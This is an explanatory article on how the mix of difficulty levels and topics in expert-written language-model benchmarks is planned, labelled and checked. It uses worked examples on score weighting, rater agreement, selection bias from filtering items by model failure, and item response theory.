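# Checking the balance of difficulty and topics in an expert-written benchmark for language models

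## What it means for a benchmark to be balanced

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a rule for scoring responses. Researchers give the same questions to several models and compare the results. Each question, together with its reference answer and scoring rule, is called an item, and a model's score is usually its average over all the items. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of an item that asks for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer counts as an error of 1, and the test score is the mean error. Most benchmarks count correct answers instead, which is equivalent.

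Designers of benchmarks in specialist subjects often publish tables that describe the mix of items. One table counts items by difficulty, with labels such as basic, intermediate and advanced. Another counts them by both difficulty and question format, which shows, for example, whether all the advanced items are multiple choice. A format is closed if the test-taker chooses an answer and open if the test-taker writes one. A third table counts items by sub-discipline. Items that share a combination of labels, such as advanced and multiple choice, form a cell.

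*BhashaBench V1* (2025), a collection of about 74,000 questions in English and Hindi on Indian subject areas, has tables for difficulty, question type and subject. *PaperArena* (2025), a set of 784 questions about scientific papers, combines three question formats with three difficulty levels. It states that a "well-proportioned allocation" across the skills tested keeps the evaluation comprehensive. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, covers 33 subdomains of physics, biology and chemistry, with 40% multiple-choice, 32% free-form and 28% numerical questions. It makes the stronger claim that this diversity ensures the benchmark probes a general capacity for prediction, but a count of questions is weak support for such a broad claim.

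### How the mix of items becomes a set of weights

The mix matters because an average over items is also a weighted average over cells. Suppose a benchmark has N items and cell k holds n_k of them. Let w_k = n_k / N be the cell's share of the items, and let s_k be the model's average score on the items in that cell. Grouping the items by cell before adding them up gives the overall score S:

S = Σ w_k s_k

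Nothing here is an assumption about models or subjects. It is the ordinary average, written so that the shares are visible.

Changing the proportion of basic and advanced items in a benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models, even if the models stay the same and no item is faulty. Suppose model A answers 90% of basic items and 40% of advanced ones correctly, while model B answers 80% and 60%. On a benchmark with 70 basic and 30 advanced items, A scores 75% and B scores 74%. With 50 of each, A scores 65% and B scores 70%.

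A benchmark's mix of topics weights its overall score, whether or not anyone chose the weights. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 items. *The WoW* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2026) classifies 12.6% of them as law, 4.6% as physics and 2.2% as chemistry. A model that improves by ten points in law therefore gains 1.26 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.22. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 disciplines, leans towards mathematics. According to *ReThinker* (2026), 976 of the 2,158 items in its text-only part are mathematical, so mathematics determines 45% of the score on that part. Computer science makes up about 10% of the items, as does biology and medicine.

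One remedy is to average accuracy over areas instead of items. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, report both micro and macro accuracy for a benchmark that follows the Next Generation Science Standards, a US curriculum framework. Micro accuracy gives every item equal weight, while macro accuracy gives each of the framework's 12 science areas equal weight, so w_k is 1/12 however many items an area has. The middle-school areas hold between 84 and 96 items each, so the two figures can hardly differ there, but they could differ a good deal on a benchmark as uneven as MMLU.

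Weighting areas equally is still a choice, because the score then depends on area boundaries that were drawn for teaching. The framework divides physical science into four areas and leaves engineering as one, so macro accuracy counts physical science four times as heavily as engineering.

### Where expert-written items come from

Whoever chooses the items chooses the weights, which makes it worth asking who that is. "Expert-written" covers several practices.

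In the strictest sense of "expert-written", specialists write the questions from scratch. The usual example is *GPQA*, a benchmark of graduate-level science. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that PhDs and PhD candidates wrote and verified. Experts write about what they know, so unless the designers assign topics in advance, each topic's share of the questions will tend to reflect how many of the writers specialize in it.

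A cheaper option is to take questions from existing exams and textbooks. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers of the previous five years on medical language models and found that 60% used public benchmarks built from medical exams. Experts wrote those questions to check whether human candidates had the baseline knowledge to practise, and the benchmarks inherit the mix of topics and difficulty that suited that purpose. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for a language model.

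Designers may also have a model draft the items and ask people to review them. Schroeder and colleagues had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 write question-and-answer pairs and a panel of three other models check them, then discarded any item on which the panel disagreed. A former school science teacher then reviewed items and found that they did not align perfectly with the curriculum standards. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model psychometrics* that researchers rarely check how well model-generated items represent the content they are meant to cover.

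A benchmark's labels can come from a different source than its questions. *BhashaBench V1* prompted a language model to act as an expert in the field and return each question's type, level, topic and subdomain. A reader of a balance table needs to know who or what labelled the questions, as well as who wrote them.

### The blueprint in educational testing

Educational testers faced the problem of accidental weights long before language models existed, and they addressed it by deciding the mix of items before anyone wrote one. This plan is called a blueprint, or table of specifications. It is typically a grid with content areas along one side, levels of thinking along the other, and the planned number of items in each cell. ASCD's *Mapping the Road to Proficiency*, a guide for teachers, traces the idea to work by Ralph Tyler in 1949 and by Benjamin Bloom and colleagues in 1971.

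Testing companies adopted the table for a practical reason: they need several versions of the same test for security, and the versions have to be similar for their scores to mean the same thing. In a 1993 research report, ACT, the company behind a US college admissions test, describes the table as a blueprint for sampling items by content, difficulty and item type. Benchmark papers now use much the same headings. A blueprint states its weights explicitly, so critics can dispute them. For example, the National Academies' *Test 1 Preprofessional Skills Test (PPST)*, a review of a reading test for prospective teachers, records 55% of the examination for literal comprehension and 45% for critical and inferential comprehension.

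Test blueprints work better for choosing items by topic than by cognitive level. *Using a Table of Specifications to Improve Teacher-Constructed Traditional Tests* (DiDonato-Barnes, Fives and Krause, 2013) reports an experiment in which some students learned to build a test from such a blueprint. These students completed the table accurately and chose items on the right subject matter, but had difficulty choosing items at the cognitive level the table specified. If the same holds for benchmark designers, the topic counts in a balance table deserve more trust than the difficulty counts.

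The main professional guidance is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A joint committee is revising the current edition, from 2014, and AERA and NCME have invited comment on major changes to the chapters that include test development.

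*A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) summarises the order of work in the 2014 edition. Developers first consider how people will interpret and use the scores. They then specify content and format, followed by administration and scoring. After that, they write items to fit the specification, screen them and review the whole test. Specifications normally fix the number of items and their formats, and often set a target for overall difficulty.

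When the meaning of a score depends on a test's content, the Standards expect developers to describe how they specified and produced that content, and to justify it in terms of the intended test-takers and the subject the test represents. The accompanying comment suggests mapping items to subject areas, which could also reveal areas with no items. If the justification relies on expert judgment, developers should report the experts' qualifications and instructions, whether they worked independently, and how closely they agreed. A table of item counts compiled after the items are written meets the descriptive requirement but does not justify the content.

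### Content validity and construct validity

The Standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test's validity therefore depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. Scores on a chemistry benchmark might show that one model recalls more textbook chemistry than another, but not that it would be more useful in a laboratory.

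Content validity is the degree to which the items represent the subject that the benchmark claims to test. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, quote an early definition by Lennon, from 1956, in which responses to the items stand as a representative sample of the responses a person would give across a whole universe of situations. They also break the idea into parts. Developers have to define the domain, represent it adequately, keep out irrelevant items, and follow a sound development process. A balance table bears mainly on the adequacy of representation, and it can do so only once somebody has defined the domain. (Recent editions of the Standards prefer the phrase "validity evidence based on test content", since strictly it is interpretations that are valid. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond keep the older term because practitioners understand it.)

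Construct validity is broader than content validity: it is the degree to which scores support claims about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, such as clinical reasoning or command of a subject. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats content validity as one of several features relevant to it. A test can have strong content validity and still have weak construct validity. For example, a geology test might match the syllabus exactly, but if the correct option is always the longest, a model could score well while knowing very little geology.

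### Balanced against what?

Coverage and balance are separate properties. A benchmark covers its subject if each part of the subject has at least one item. Alaa and colleagues illustrate the point with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire for measuring depression. A 1982 comparison with the nine diagnostic criteria then in use found that the questionnaire captured six, addressed two only partly and left out agitation. That omission is a failure of coverage, and reweighting the other questions would not fix it.

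A benchmark is balanced to the extent that the share of items in each cell matches a target share, so balance has no meaning without a target distribution. If w_k is the actual share for cell k and t_k is the target share, a simple measure of imbalance is half the sum of the absolute differences between w_k and t_k. This is the fraction of items that would have to move to another cell to meet the target.

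For example, Schroeder and colleagues stated a target of 34 recall items, 33 conceptual items and 33 applied items for their middle-school benchmark. The final counts suggest that this target applied to each of the 12 areas. These categories describe kinds of thinking rather than difficulty, but the arithmetic for checking balance is the same.

| Level | Items planned | Items in final set | Target share | Final share |
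|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 408 | 329 | 34% | 30.5% |
| Conceptual | 396 | 376 | 33% | 34.9% |
| Applied | 396 | 373 | 33% | 34.6% |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,078 | 100% | 100% |

The final set is close to the target, differing by about 3.5% of items. Recall is slightly underrepresented, with about 19% of its planned items missing, compared with 5 or 6% at the other two levels. Quality screening can shift the mix even when the plan was even, so balance should be judged by the final count. For a user who wants half the items to test applied reasoning and a quarter to test each of the other two levels, the same 1,078 items are more than 15% off target.

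A benchmark's balance can be judged against several defensible targets. Equal shares are easy to state and make areas easy to compare, but few subjects divide into equally important parts. Shares based on a syllabus reflect what is taught. For medicine, Alaa and colleagues propose using hospital records, which show how often each condition occurs in a given population. That target suits claims about routine care, but would leave few items for rare diseases that a doctor must not miss. Designers can also use the word "balanced" loosely. *PaperArena* calls its spread across skills "notably balanced" and, in the same description, points to a deliberate focus on medium-difficulty questions. Both choices may be reasonable, but they cannot both meet a target of equal shares.

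Benchmarks often have no target mix of topics and difficulty. Freiesleben observes that researchers frequently select data because it is available, not because it is representative, and argues that they should set out a theory of the ability being tested before they build the test. Most designers of a subject benchmark will not attempt this, but they could at least list the topics and difficulty levels and give a reason for each one's share, so that readers can disagree with their choices.

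### Checks before and after a model answers

Anyone who has the items and their labels can calculate the shares w_k in the formula for S without running a model. They can also count formats within each level, map items to topics, look for empty cells, and ask a second group of experts to relabel the items to see whether the labels agree. These checks require few resources, and designers can make them while there is still time to commission more items.

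The cell scores s_k, empirical difficulty and precision can be estimated only from test-takers' answers to the items. Empirical difficulty is how hard an item proves to be, most simply measured as the proportion of test-takers who get it right. Precision concerns how far a cell's average would move if the designers had drawn different items of the same kind. Schroeder and colleagues gave their items to nine models, three times each, and used the results to examine the individual items. Educational testers make the equivalent check by field-testing items on a sample of people who resemble the intended candidates, as Cizek and colleagues recommend. Benchmark designers find it harder to get such a sample, because the intended candidates include models that nobody has built yet.

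An expert assigns a difficulty label such as "advanced" after reading the item and before anyone has answered it, but readers of the table will take the label as a statement about how well test-takers will do.

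## Sorting questions into basic, intermediate and advanced

A question can be called advanced because test-takers are likely to get it wrong, because understanding it takes a lot of training, or because answering it takes reasoning rather than recall. Often all three are true, but not always. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes only a routine method learned in primary school, but most people would get the answer wrong if they had to work it out in their heads. Writing down the Schrödinger equation takes a physics education, but a physicist simply recalls it. Two experts who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether either question is advanced, because they use the word in different senses.

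Benchmark designers assign difficulty levels in four main ways. They ask experts to judge each item against written criteria, keep the level of the course or exam it came from, ask a language model to judge it, or count how many models fail it.

### Separate scales for difficulty and expertise

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) has 769 multiple-choice questions on quantum science, drawn from university course materials. Three researchers in the field gave each question two separate ratings, one for difficulty, from 1 to 5, and one for the expertise it requires, from 1 to 4.

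| Level | Difficulty | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is immediate | Non-specialists can understand the question |
| 2 | The solution is obvious and the calculation simple | People who have studied physics can understand it |
| 3 | The solution comes to mind quickly but takes some tedious steps | Readers of technical texts in the field can understand it |
| 4 | The solution takes some thought, or is obvious but very tedious | Only researchers in the field can understand it |
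| 5 | The solution is hard to identify | (no such level) |

With two scales, an item can be both specialized and easy. Neither scale directly estimates the chance of a wrong answer, though. For example, the experts gave difficulty level 2 to a question about whether two operators form a complete set of commuting observables (roughly, quantities that physicists can measure together and that jointly identify a quantum state). On average, the models answered it correctly only 29.2% of the time. An expert sees at once which conditions to check, but there are several, and the model whose reasoning Minami and colleagues examined skipped some of them.

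Level 4 of the difficulty scale also covers both items that require thought and items that are very tedious. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reason would want to separate the two.

### Scales for the kind of thinking

Bloom's taxonomy is the best-known scale that educational testers use to sort questions into levels. According to *Understanding Depth of Knowledge and Cognitive Complexity*, a resource for teachers, Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published it in 1956 with six levels, from recalling facts to evaluation. A guide by Lindsey Shorser applies the taxonomy to university mathematics. It defines knowledge as retaining facts, terms and methods, comprehension as grasping or interpreting them, application as using them in a new way to solve a problem, and analysis as finding patterns and supporting inferences with evidence. The last two levels are synthesis and evaluation.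 A 2001 revision by Anderson and Krathwohl renamed the levels, which are now usually given as remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create.

At the lower levels, stating the boiling point of water at sea level is remembering, explaining why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain is understanding, and estimating its boiling point at a given altitude is applying. A page from the Mathematical Association of America describes each category as more complex than the one before and as building on it.

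Norman Webb, in *Webb Alignment Criteria*, defines four depth-of-knowledge levels, which he uses to check whether a test demands as much thinking as the curriculum it is supposed to match:

- Level 1, recall, covers facts, definitions and simple procedures.
- Level 2, skill or concept, requires some decision about how to approach the problem.
- Level 3, strategic thinking, requires reasoning, planning and the use of evidence.
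- Level 4, extended thinking, requires complex reasoning that connects several ideas, usually over a long period.

A task does not rank higher on Webb's scale just because it takes longer. Measuring a river's temperature every day for a month and plotting the results is at Level 2, while designing a study of the river that takes several variables into account is at Level 4. By the same reasoning, a tedious calculation would not raise a quantum physics question's level on Webb's scale, although it could raise the question's difficulty rating in *QuantumBench*.

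Labellers cannot determine a question's level from its verb alone. Webb points out that questions using "explain" or "describe" can belong to different levels, depending on what the student has to explain or describe. This may be partly why the students in DiDonato-Barnes and colleagues' experiment had trouble choosing items at a specified cognitive level.

Language models do not always make more errors on questions that require a higher level of thinking. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) generated scenarios in which someone fails to follow good practice in teaching, dietetics or caregiving. They turned each scenario into four multiple-choice items, one for each level of Bloom's taxonomy from remember to analyze. They left out evaluate and create, arguing that multiple-choice questions cannot validly test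 them. In teaching, GPT-4o answered 71% of the remember items and 88% of the analyze items correctly. Its scores in dietetics were 66% on remember and 61% on analyze. The wording may partly explain the teaching result, because the analyze items list pros and cons for each option, which gives a model more to compare with the scenario.

### Expert judgment against written criteria

When experts set the levels, each expert reads the item and a description of each level, then gives the item one label. The designers then have to combine the experts' labels. Minami and colleagues used three of the paper's own authors as raters, met beforehand to go through the guidelines, and let raters skip items outside their specialism. They used the median rating as the final label.

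Items averaged 2.68 for difficulty and 2.37 for expertise, and none reached level 5, the top of both scales. The benchmark therefore covers standard coursework and does not reach research level. Using the median of three ratings may have contributed slightly to the lack of level 5 items, because an item gets that level only if at least two raters choose it.

*OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 3,171 items in 19 subfields of materials science, and experts gave each item a single label of easy, medium or hard. They considered the knowledge required, the depth of reasoning, the interpretation of images and other non-text material, and the complexity of the calculation. Liu and colleagues give no weights for these factors, so a question that needs obscure knowledge and no calculation could get the same label as a long calculation from a first-year course. A model's score on the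 hard items therefore gives little indication of which of these factors causes its errors.

The three difficulty levels appear in broadly similar proportions across the benchmark's four main areas, and Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the evaluation is balanced in difficulty. The comparison is valid only if experts in different areas used the same standard to separate medium questions from hard ones. Specialists in gemstones and in welding have no obvious shared standard for "hard" unless they label some of the same questions.

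The models' results give some reason to doubt that the experts' labels separate medium questions from hard ones. On calculation questions, the models got 28 to 40% of the required answers exactly right at the easy level, but less than 11% at both the medium and hard levels. Most did slightly better on hard questions than on medium ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the levels contain different mixes of topics and answer types.

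In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also use difficulty in another sense, to compare whole benchmarks. They call a benchmark easy if the best model scored above 65 when the benchmark came out, and difficult if the best model scored below 50. These ratings measure model performance at a particular date, whereas the item labels are expert judgments.

### Levels inherited from a course or exam

It takes less work to keep the level the source gave each question, such as a course year or an exam tier, because nobody has to read the questions again. Only questions that already have a level get a label. The label keeps the meaning it had at the source, which may differ from what users of the benchmark expect.

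Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UGMathBench* from 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems in their university's online homework system and kept the system's six difficulty levels. The levels follow Bloom's taxonomy, so they rank difficulty by the kind of thinking a problem requires. The problems are spread very unevenly, with 3,606 in levels 2 and 3 combined, 12 in level 6, and 54 with no level.

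The levels are hard to compare across subjects. About 16% of the arithmetic problems are at level 5, compared with less than 1% of the probability problems. This is probably because the people who tagged the problems had different courses in mind, or stretched the scale to fit the range of problems in each course, rather than because arithmetic is harder. A balance table that adds up level 5 problems across subjects therefore combines problems that may have little in common.

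The homework system also records students' answers, which could have provided a more direct measure of difficulty. Xu and colleagues looked up the records for 100 randomly chosen problems and found that students got 56.5% right on their first attempt and 96.1% by their last. Few sources of questions keep such records, but designers with access to them could report each problem's success rate alongside its tag.

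### Labels from a language model

A language model can assign levels quickly enough for benchmarks with tens of thousands of items, such as *BhashaBench V1*. Designers give the model each item and a description of the levels, and it returns a label, sometimes with a reason. Experts may then check a sample.

Minami and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat-latest the same written criteria as their three researchers and compared the labels. The model's difficulty labels were higher overall. The researchers placed most items at level 2 or 3, while the model spread its labels roughly evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. It also tended to overrate the expertise required. Minami and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected that few items were extreme and then chosen more or less at random among the middle levels, or that the long descriptions and many equations may have made elementary problems look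 harder.

It matters which explanation is right because designers can correct for a model that rates everything one level too high by moving every label down, but no adjustment will recover the missing information if the model chooses at random among the middle levels. In either case, the balance table depends on the choice of labeller. The benchmark's 769 items are mostly easy and standard under the researchers' labels, but they would appear well spread over three levels under the model's labels, and a designer could present that as evidence of balance.

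Spot-checks help, but small ones leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose experts check 50 of 1,000 labels and disagree with five. The observed error rate is 10%, but a standard calculation of sampling error shows that the rate for all 1,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If only a tenth of the items are advanced, a random sample of 50 will contain about five of them, too few to show whether that label is reliable. Sampling equally from each level would give a better check. The experts should also label the items before seeing the model's labels, since it is easy to accept an existing label, and report whether the model mostly rates items too hard or too easy.

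### Measuring agreement between raters

Whether experts or a model assigned the labels, a second rater can show how much the labels depend on the rater. Suppose two experts independently label the same 100 items. In the table below, the rows are the first expert's labels and the columns are the second's.

| | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
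| Intermediate | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Advanced | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 43 | 17 | 100 |

The experts agree on the 67 items along the diagonal (30 + 25 + 12), or 67%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two people each labeled 80% of items intermediate, 10% basic and 10% advanced without reading them, we would expect them to agree on 66%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

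κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the product of the two experts' shares for each level, summed over the three levels, which gives 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.43 + 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.366. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.366) / (1 − 0.366), or about 0.48. This means the experts reached a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

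Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits unordered categories such as branches of chemistry. Difficulty levels have an order, so a split between basic and advanced is worse than one between basic and intermediate. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account. In its simplest form, it compares the average distance between the two experts' labels with the distance expected by chance. In the example, all 33 disagreements are one level apart, so the average distance is 0.33 levels. The distance expected by chance is 0.782 levels, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33/0.782, or about 0.58.

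If the rows had been 29/6/5, 6/30/4 and 5/7/8, each expert's totals, the 67% agreement and the kappa of 0.48 would be unchanged. But ten items would now be basic to one expert and advanced to the other, and weighted kappa would fall to 0.45. Only weighted kappa reflects the more serious disagreement between the second pair of experts. Some analysts square the distances, which penalises large disagreements more heavily and would give 0.69 for the original table, so the weights should be published with the result.

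A balance table can hide this kind of disagreement. The first expert in the original example would publish a split of 40/40/20 and the second a split of 40/43/17. The two tables differ by only 3% of items, yet the experts disagree about a third of the individual labels. They agreed on only 12 of the 25 items that at least one of them called advanced. A comparison of models on the advanced items would therefore use a rather different test depending on which expert did the labelling.

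Minami and colleagues publish median ratings from three raters but no measure of agreement. They could have averaged kappa over the three pairs of raters. Even a high kappa would show only that the raters apply the criteria in the same way. Experts with the same training may make the same mistakes about how hard a question is for other people or for models.

### Levels set by the models that fail

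Designers can avoid judgment almost entirely by giving the items to several models, calculating the success rate for each item, and dividing the items into levels at chosen thresholds. This is the only one of the four methods that directly measures the chance of a wrong answer, but the result applies just to the models tested.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Ever-Evolving Science Exam*, used this method to sort more than 100,000 science questions into easy, medium and hard. Experts set the level by hand where models gave inconsistent results or the question was ambiguous. Experts and language models then revised many questions, mainly easy ones, to make them harder, for example by adding plausible wrong options. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *NOVA-63*, went further and used model failure to select questions. They built a benchmark of 89,107 multiple-choice questions in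 14 languages from those that large models answered correctly less than half the time.

Keeping only the items that certain models fail puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 items correctly. Both get the same 45 right, each gets another 15 right that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 25. If the designers keep only the 40 items that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. This difference comes entirely from the selection. Using a panel of models and a 50% threshold reduces the effect but does not remove it.

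This complicates some of the findings from *NOVA-63*. All 13 models in the screening were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Zhang and colleagues found that closed models outperformed open ones on the finished benchmark. Closed models may well have been better, but the screening would have widened the gap. The screening also used models trained for chat or reasoning. On the finished benchmark, base models, which lack that training, tended to beat their chat versions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in the evaluation method are responsible. The screening is another possible cause, because it removed many questions that the chat versions could answer.

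A similar effect may contribute to the gap between people and models on Wang and colleagues' test. Human experts scored 84.7% on a set of 500 items from the revised pool, while the best of 32 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 40.3%. The items had been through a process designed to make them hard for models, with no attempt to make them hard for people.

The other side effect is a larger share of faulty items. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the item looks hard. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong reference answers, and models fail all of them along with a quarter of the 960 sound items. A filter that keeps only the items models fail retains 240 sound items and all 40 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 4% to 14%.

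Xu and colleagues' error analysis shows the same effect in real items, where looking only at problems that one model had failed more than doubled the share of bad questions. They sampled 100 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had got wrong in at least one of three versions, and judged 19 of the 300 versions (6.3%) to be bad questions, for instance because a variable was undefined. Their estimate for the whole benchmark was 2.7%.

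Zhang and colleagues knew of this risk and discarded questions that showed warning signs. They removed every question that fewer than 30% of models answered correctly while more than half chose the same wrong option, because people who inspected such questions found errors in up to 90% of them. They also removed questions on which the small models' accuracy was more than 1.2 times that of the large models.

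These checks can remove good questions and miss faulty ones. If 90% of the questions with a popular wrong answer are faulty, the other 10% are sound questions that invite a particular mistake, and these are often worth keeping. A question with a missing detail may lead models to guess among all the options, so no single wrong answer stands out. An expert could catch some of these faulty questions by solving the remaining questions without seeing the reference answer, but that brings back much of the labour the method was meant to save.

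Designers can reduce the bias by screening with models they do not intend to rank and by keeping items from the whole range of success rates. They would still need to choose the screening models carefully, because models from the same developer or with similar training data tend to make some of the same mistakes.

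## Whether difficulty labels match what people and models find hard

A difficulty label based on judgment is a prediction that test-takers will do worse on advanced items than on basic ones. Educational researchers have long checked such predictions against students' answers. Their results are useful to benchmark designers because the experts in these studies knew the test-takers far better than anyone knows the next language model.

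### Experts' predictions and students' results

Ten Brazilian medical schools give their students the same annual exam, called a progress test. For the 2018 test, a panel of specialists discussed each multiple-choice item and agreed on whether final-year students would find it easy, medium or difficult. Easy meant fewer than 40% would get it wrong, medium meant 40 to 80%, and difficult meant more than 80%. *Relationships between Bloom’s taxonomy, judges’ estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* (Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues, 2020) compared these labels with the answers of 771 final-year students. The label matched the result for 65 of the 119 items, or just over 54%.

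The panel got the order of the levels right. On average, 28% of students got the "easy" items wrong, compared with 37% for "medium" and 49% for "difficult". But the panel often expected students to struggle more than they did, with 41 items easier than their labels and only 13 harder.

The match rate looks worse when compared with labelling every item easy, which would have matched 66% of the students' results. The panel labelled 62 items easy, 41 medium and 16 difficult. By the students' results, 79 were easy and one was difficult, which leaves 39 medium. (The paper prints 82 medium items, but that would bring the total to 162, not 119.) Cohen's kappa between the panel's labels and the students' results is only about 0.16.

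The cut-offs partly explain the mismatch. Each item had four options, so students guessing at random would get about 75% wrong. An item could count as difficult only if students did worse than chance, which usually takes a very tempting wrong option. The counts in a balance table therefore depend on the cut-offs as well as on how the items rank by difficulty. A table based on the panel's labels would show 13% of items as difficult, while one based on the students' results would show less than 1%.

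The Brazilian panel agreed on its labels through discussion, so the study could not measure how much the individual specialists differed. Bourque, Skinner and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method*, collected separate ratings from 49 physicians for 203 items in a Canadian certification exam in internal medicine. Agreement on difficulty was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.10. The correlation between the difficulty ratings and the success rates of 194 candidates near the pass mark was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The difficulty ratings correlated much more strongly (0.70) with the same physicians' ratings of each item's relevance, so the physicians may not have separated difficulty from relevance.

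The raters in the Canadian study had a hard task. Most items had success rates of 70 to 100%, so there was little variation to predict, and the raters had only 35 minutes of training. Bourque and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same rating method in which the combined ratings correlated at about 0.40 with success rates.

More training may not make experts much better at predicting difficulty. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar (1981) gave subject experts extended training before they predicted the difficulty of items from a test of written English. Their predictions were still not highly accurate, and the experts could not identify what made items hard.

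Even people who know the test-takers may misjudge how hard they will find each question. In Impara and Plake (1998), *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, 26 sixth-grade teachers estimated how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers were more accurate about the whole group than about borderline pupils, but not very accurate about either.

### Labels and models' accuracy

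The simplest way to check difficulty labels against language models is to compare the models' accuracy at each level. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) does this for IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Each question comes with a passage with the information needed to answer it. The labels reflect the number of reasoning steps. The 160 easy items require a single step, the 182 medium items combine several clauses or need a calculation, and the 64 hard items draw on several documents or need complex arithmetic.

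Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. The table shows those three, two models with different patterns, and the average of all 12.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5% | 74.7% | 81.2% |
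| Average of all 12 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

Accuracy at three difficulty levels can fall in six orders, so about two of the 12 models would show a steady decline from easy to hard even if the labels were meaningless. With 64 hard items, a single model's accuracy at that level could easily be off by ten points. Average accuracy over all 12 models is less noisy, and it stays flat across the three levels.

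One of the three steady falls across levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is also doubtful because Pall attributes it to the scoring. Pall matched answers against a reference text, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.1% overall by this method but 94.8% when another language model judged most of the answers.

Pall suggests that the hard items are easier than they look because they usually spell out the chain of amendments that a reader has to follow. Medium items more often depend on one qualifying clause that is easy to miss. The type of task affected scores far more than the difficulty level did. On average, the models scored 67.2% on numerical questions and 91.5% on questions about whether two passages contradict each other. However, the answer to 53 of the 62 contradiction questions is "no", so a model could score well on them by always answering "no".

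*FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) tested 72 models, and the items labelled medium were the hardest for them. Medium items involved calculation more often than hard ones (8.8% against 5.1%). The correct option was also the longest in only 40.5% of medium items, against 55.6% of hard ones, so a model that prefers long options would gain more on the hard items. Together with the similar result for calculation questions in *OmniMatBench*, this suggests that labellers have particular trouble separating the upper two levels.

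### Estimating difficulty with item response theory

Accuracy at each difficulty level shows whether items labeled harder are harder on average, but not which items are easier or harder than their labels suggest. Finding those items requires a measure of difficulty for each item, such as the failure rate, the proportion of models that get it wrong. Many researchers instead use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together from the answers.

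The simplest version, known as the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, which is just a number summarising performance on these items, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit higher than b, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Only the difference between θ and b affects the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average ability.

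To estimate θ and b, analysts start with a table of right and wrong answers that has one row per model and one column per item. Any set of values for θ and b gives a probability for each entry, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole table. In the most basic method, software adjusts the values until that probability is as high as possible.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that failure rates can mislead because they don't account for how capable the failing models are. Suppose designers test a first batch of items on weak models with an ability of −1 and a second batch on strong models with an ability of 1. Two items, one from each batch, can have difficulties of −1 and 1 and still both have a failure rate of 50%. The strong models would get the first item right 88% of the time, and the weak models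 would get the second right 12% of the time. Item response theory can put both batches on one scale, as long as some models answer items from both.

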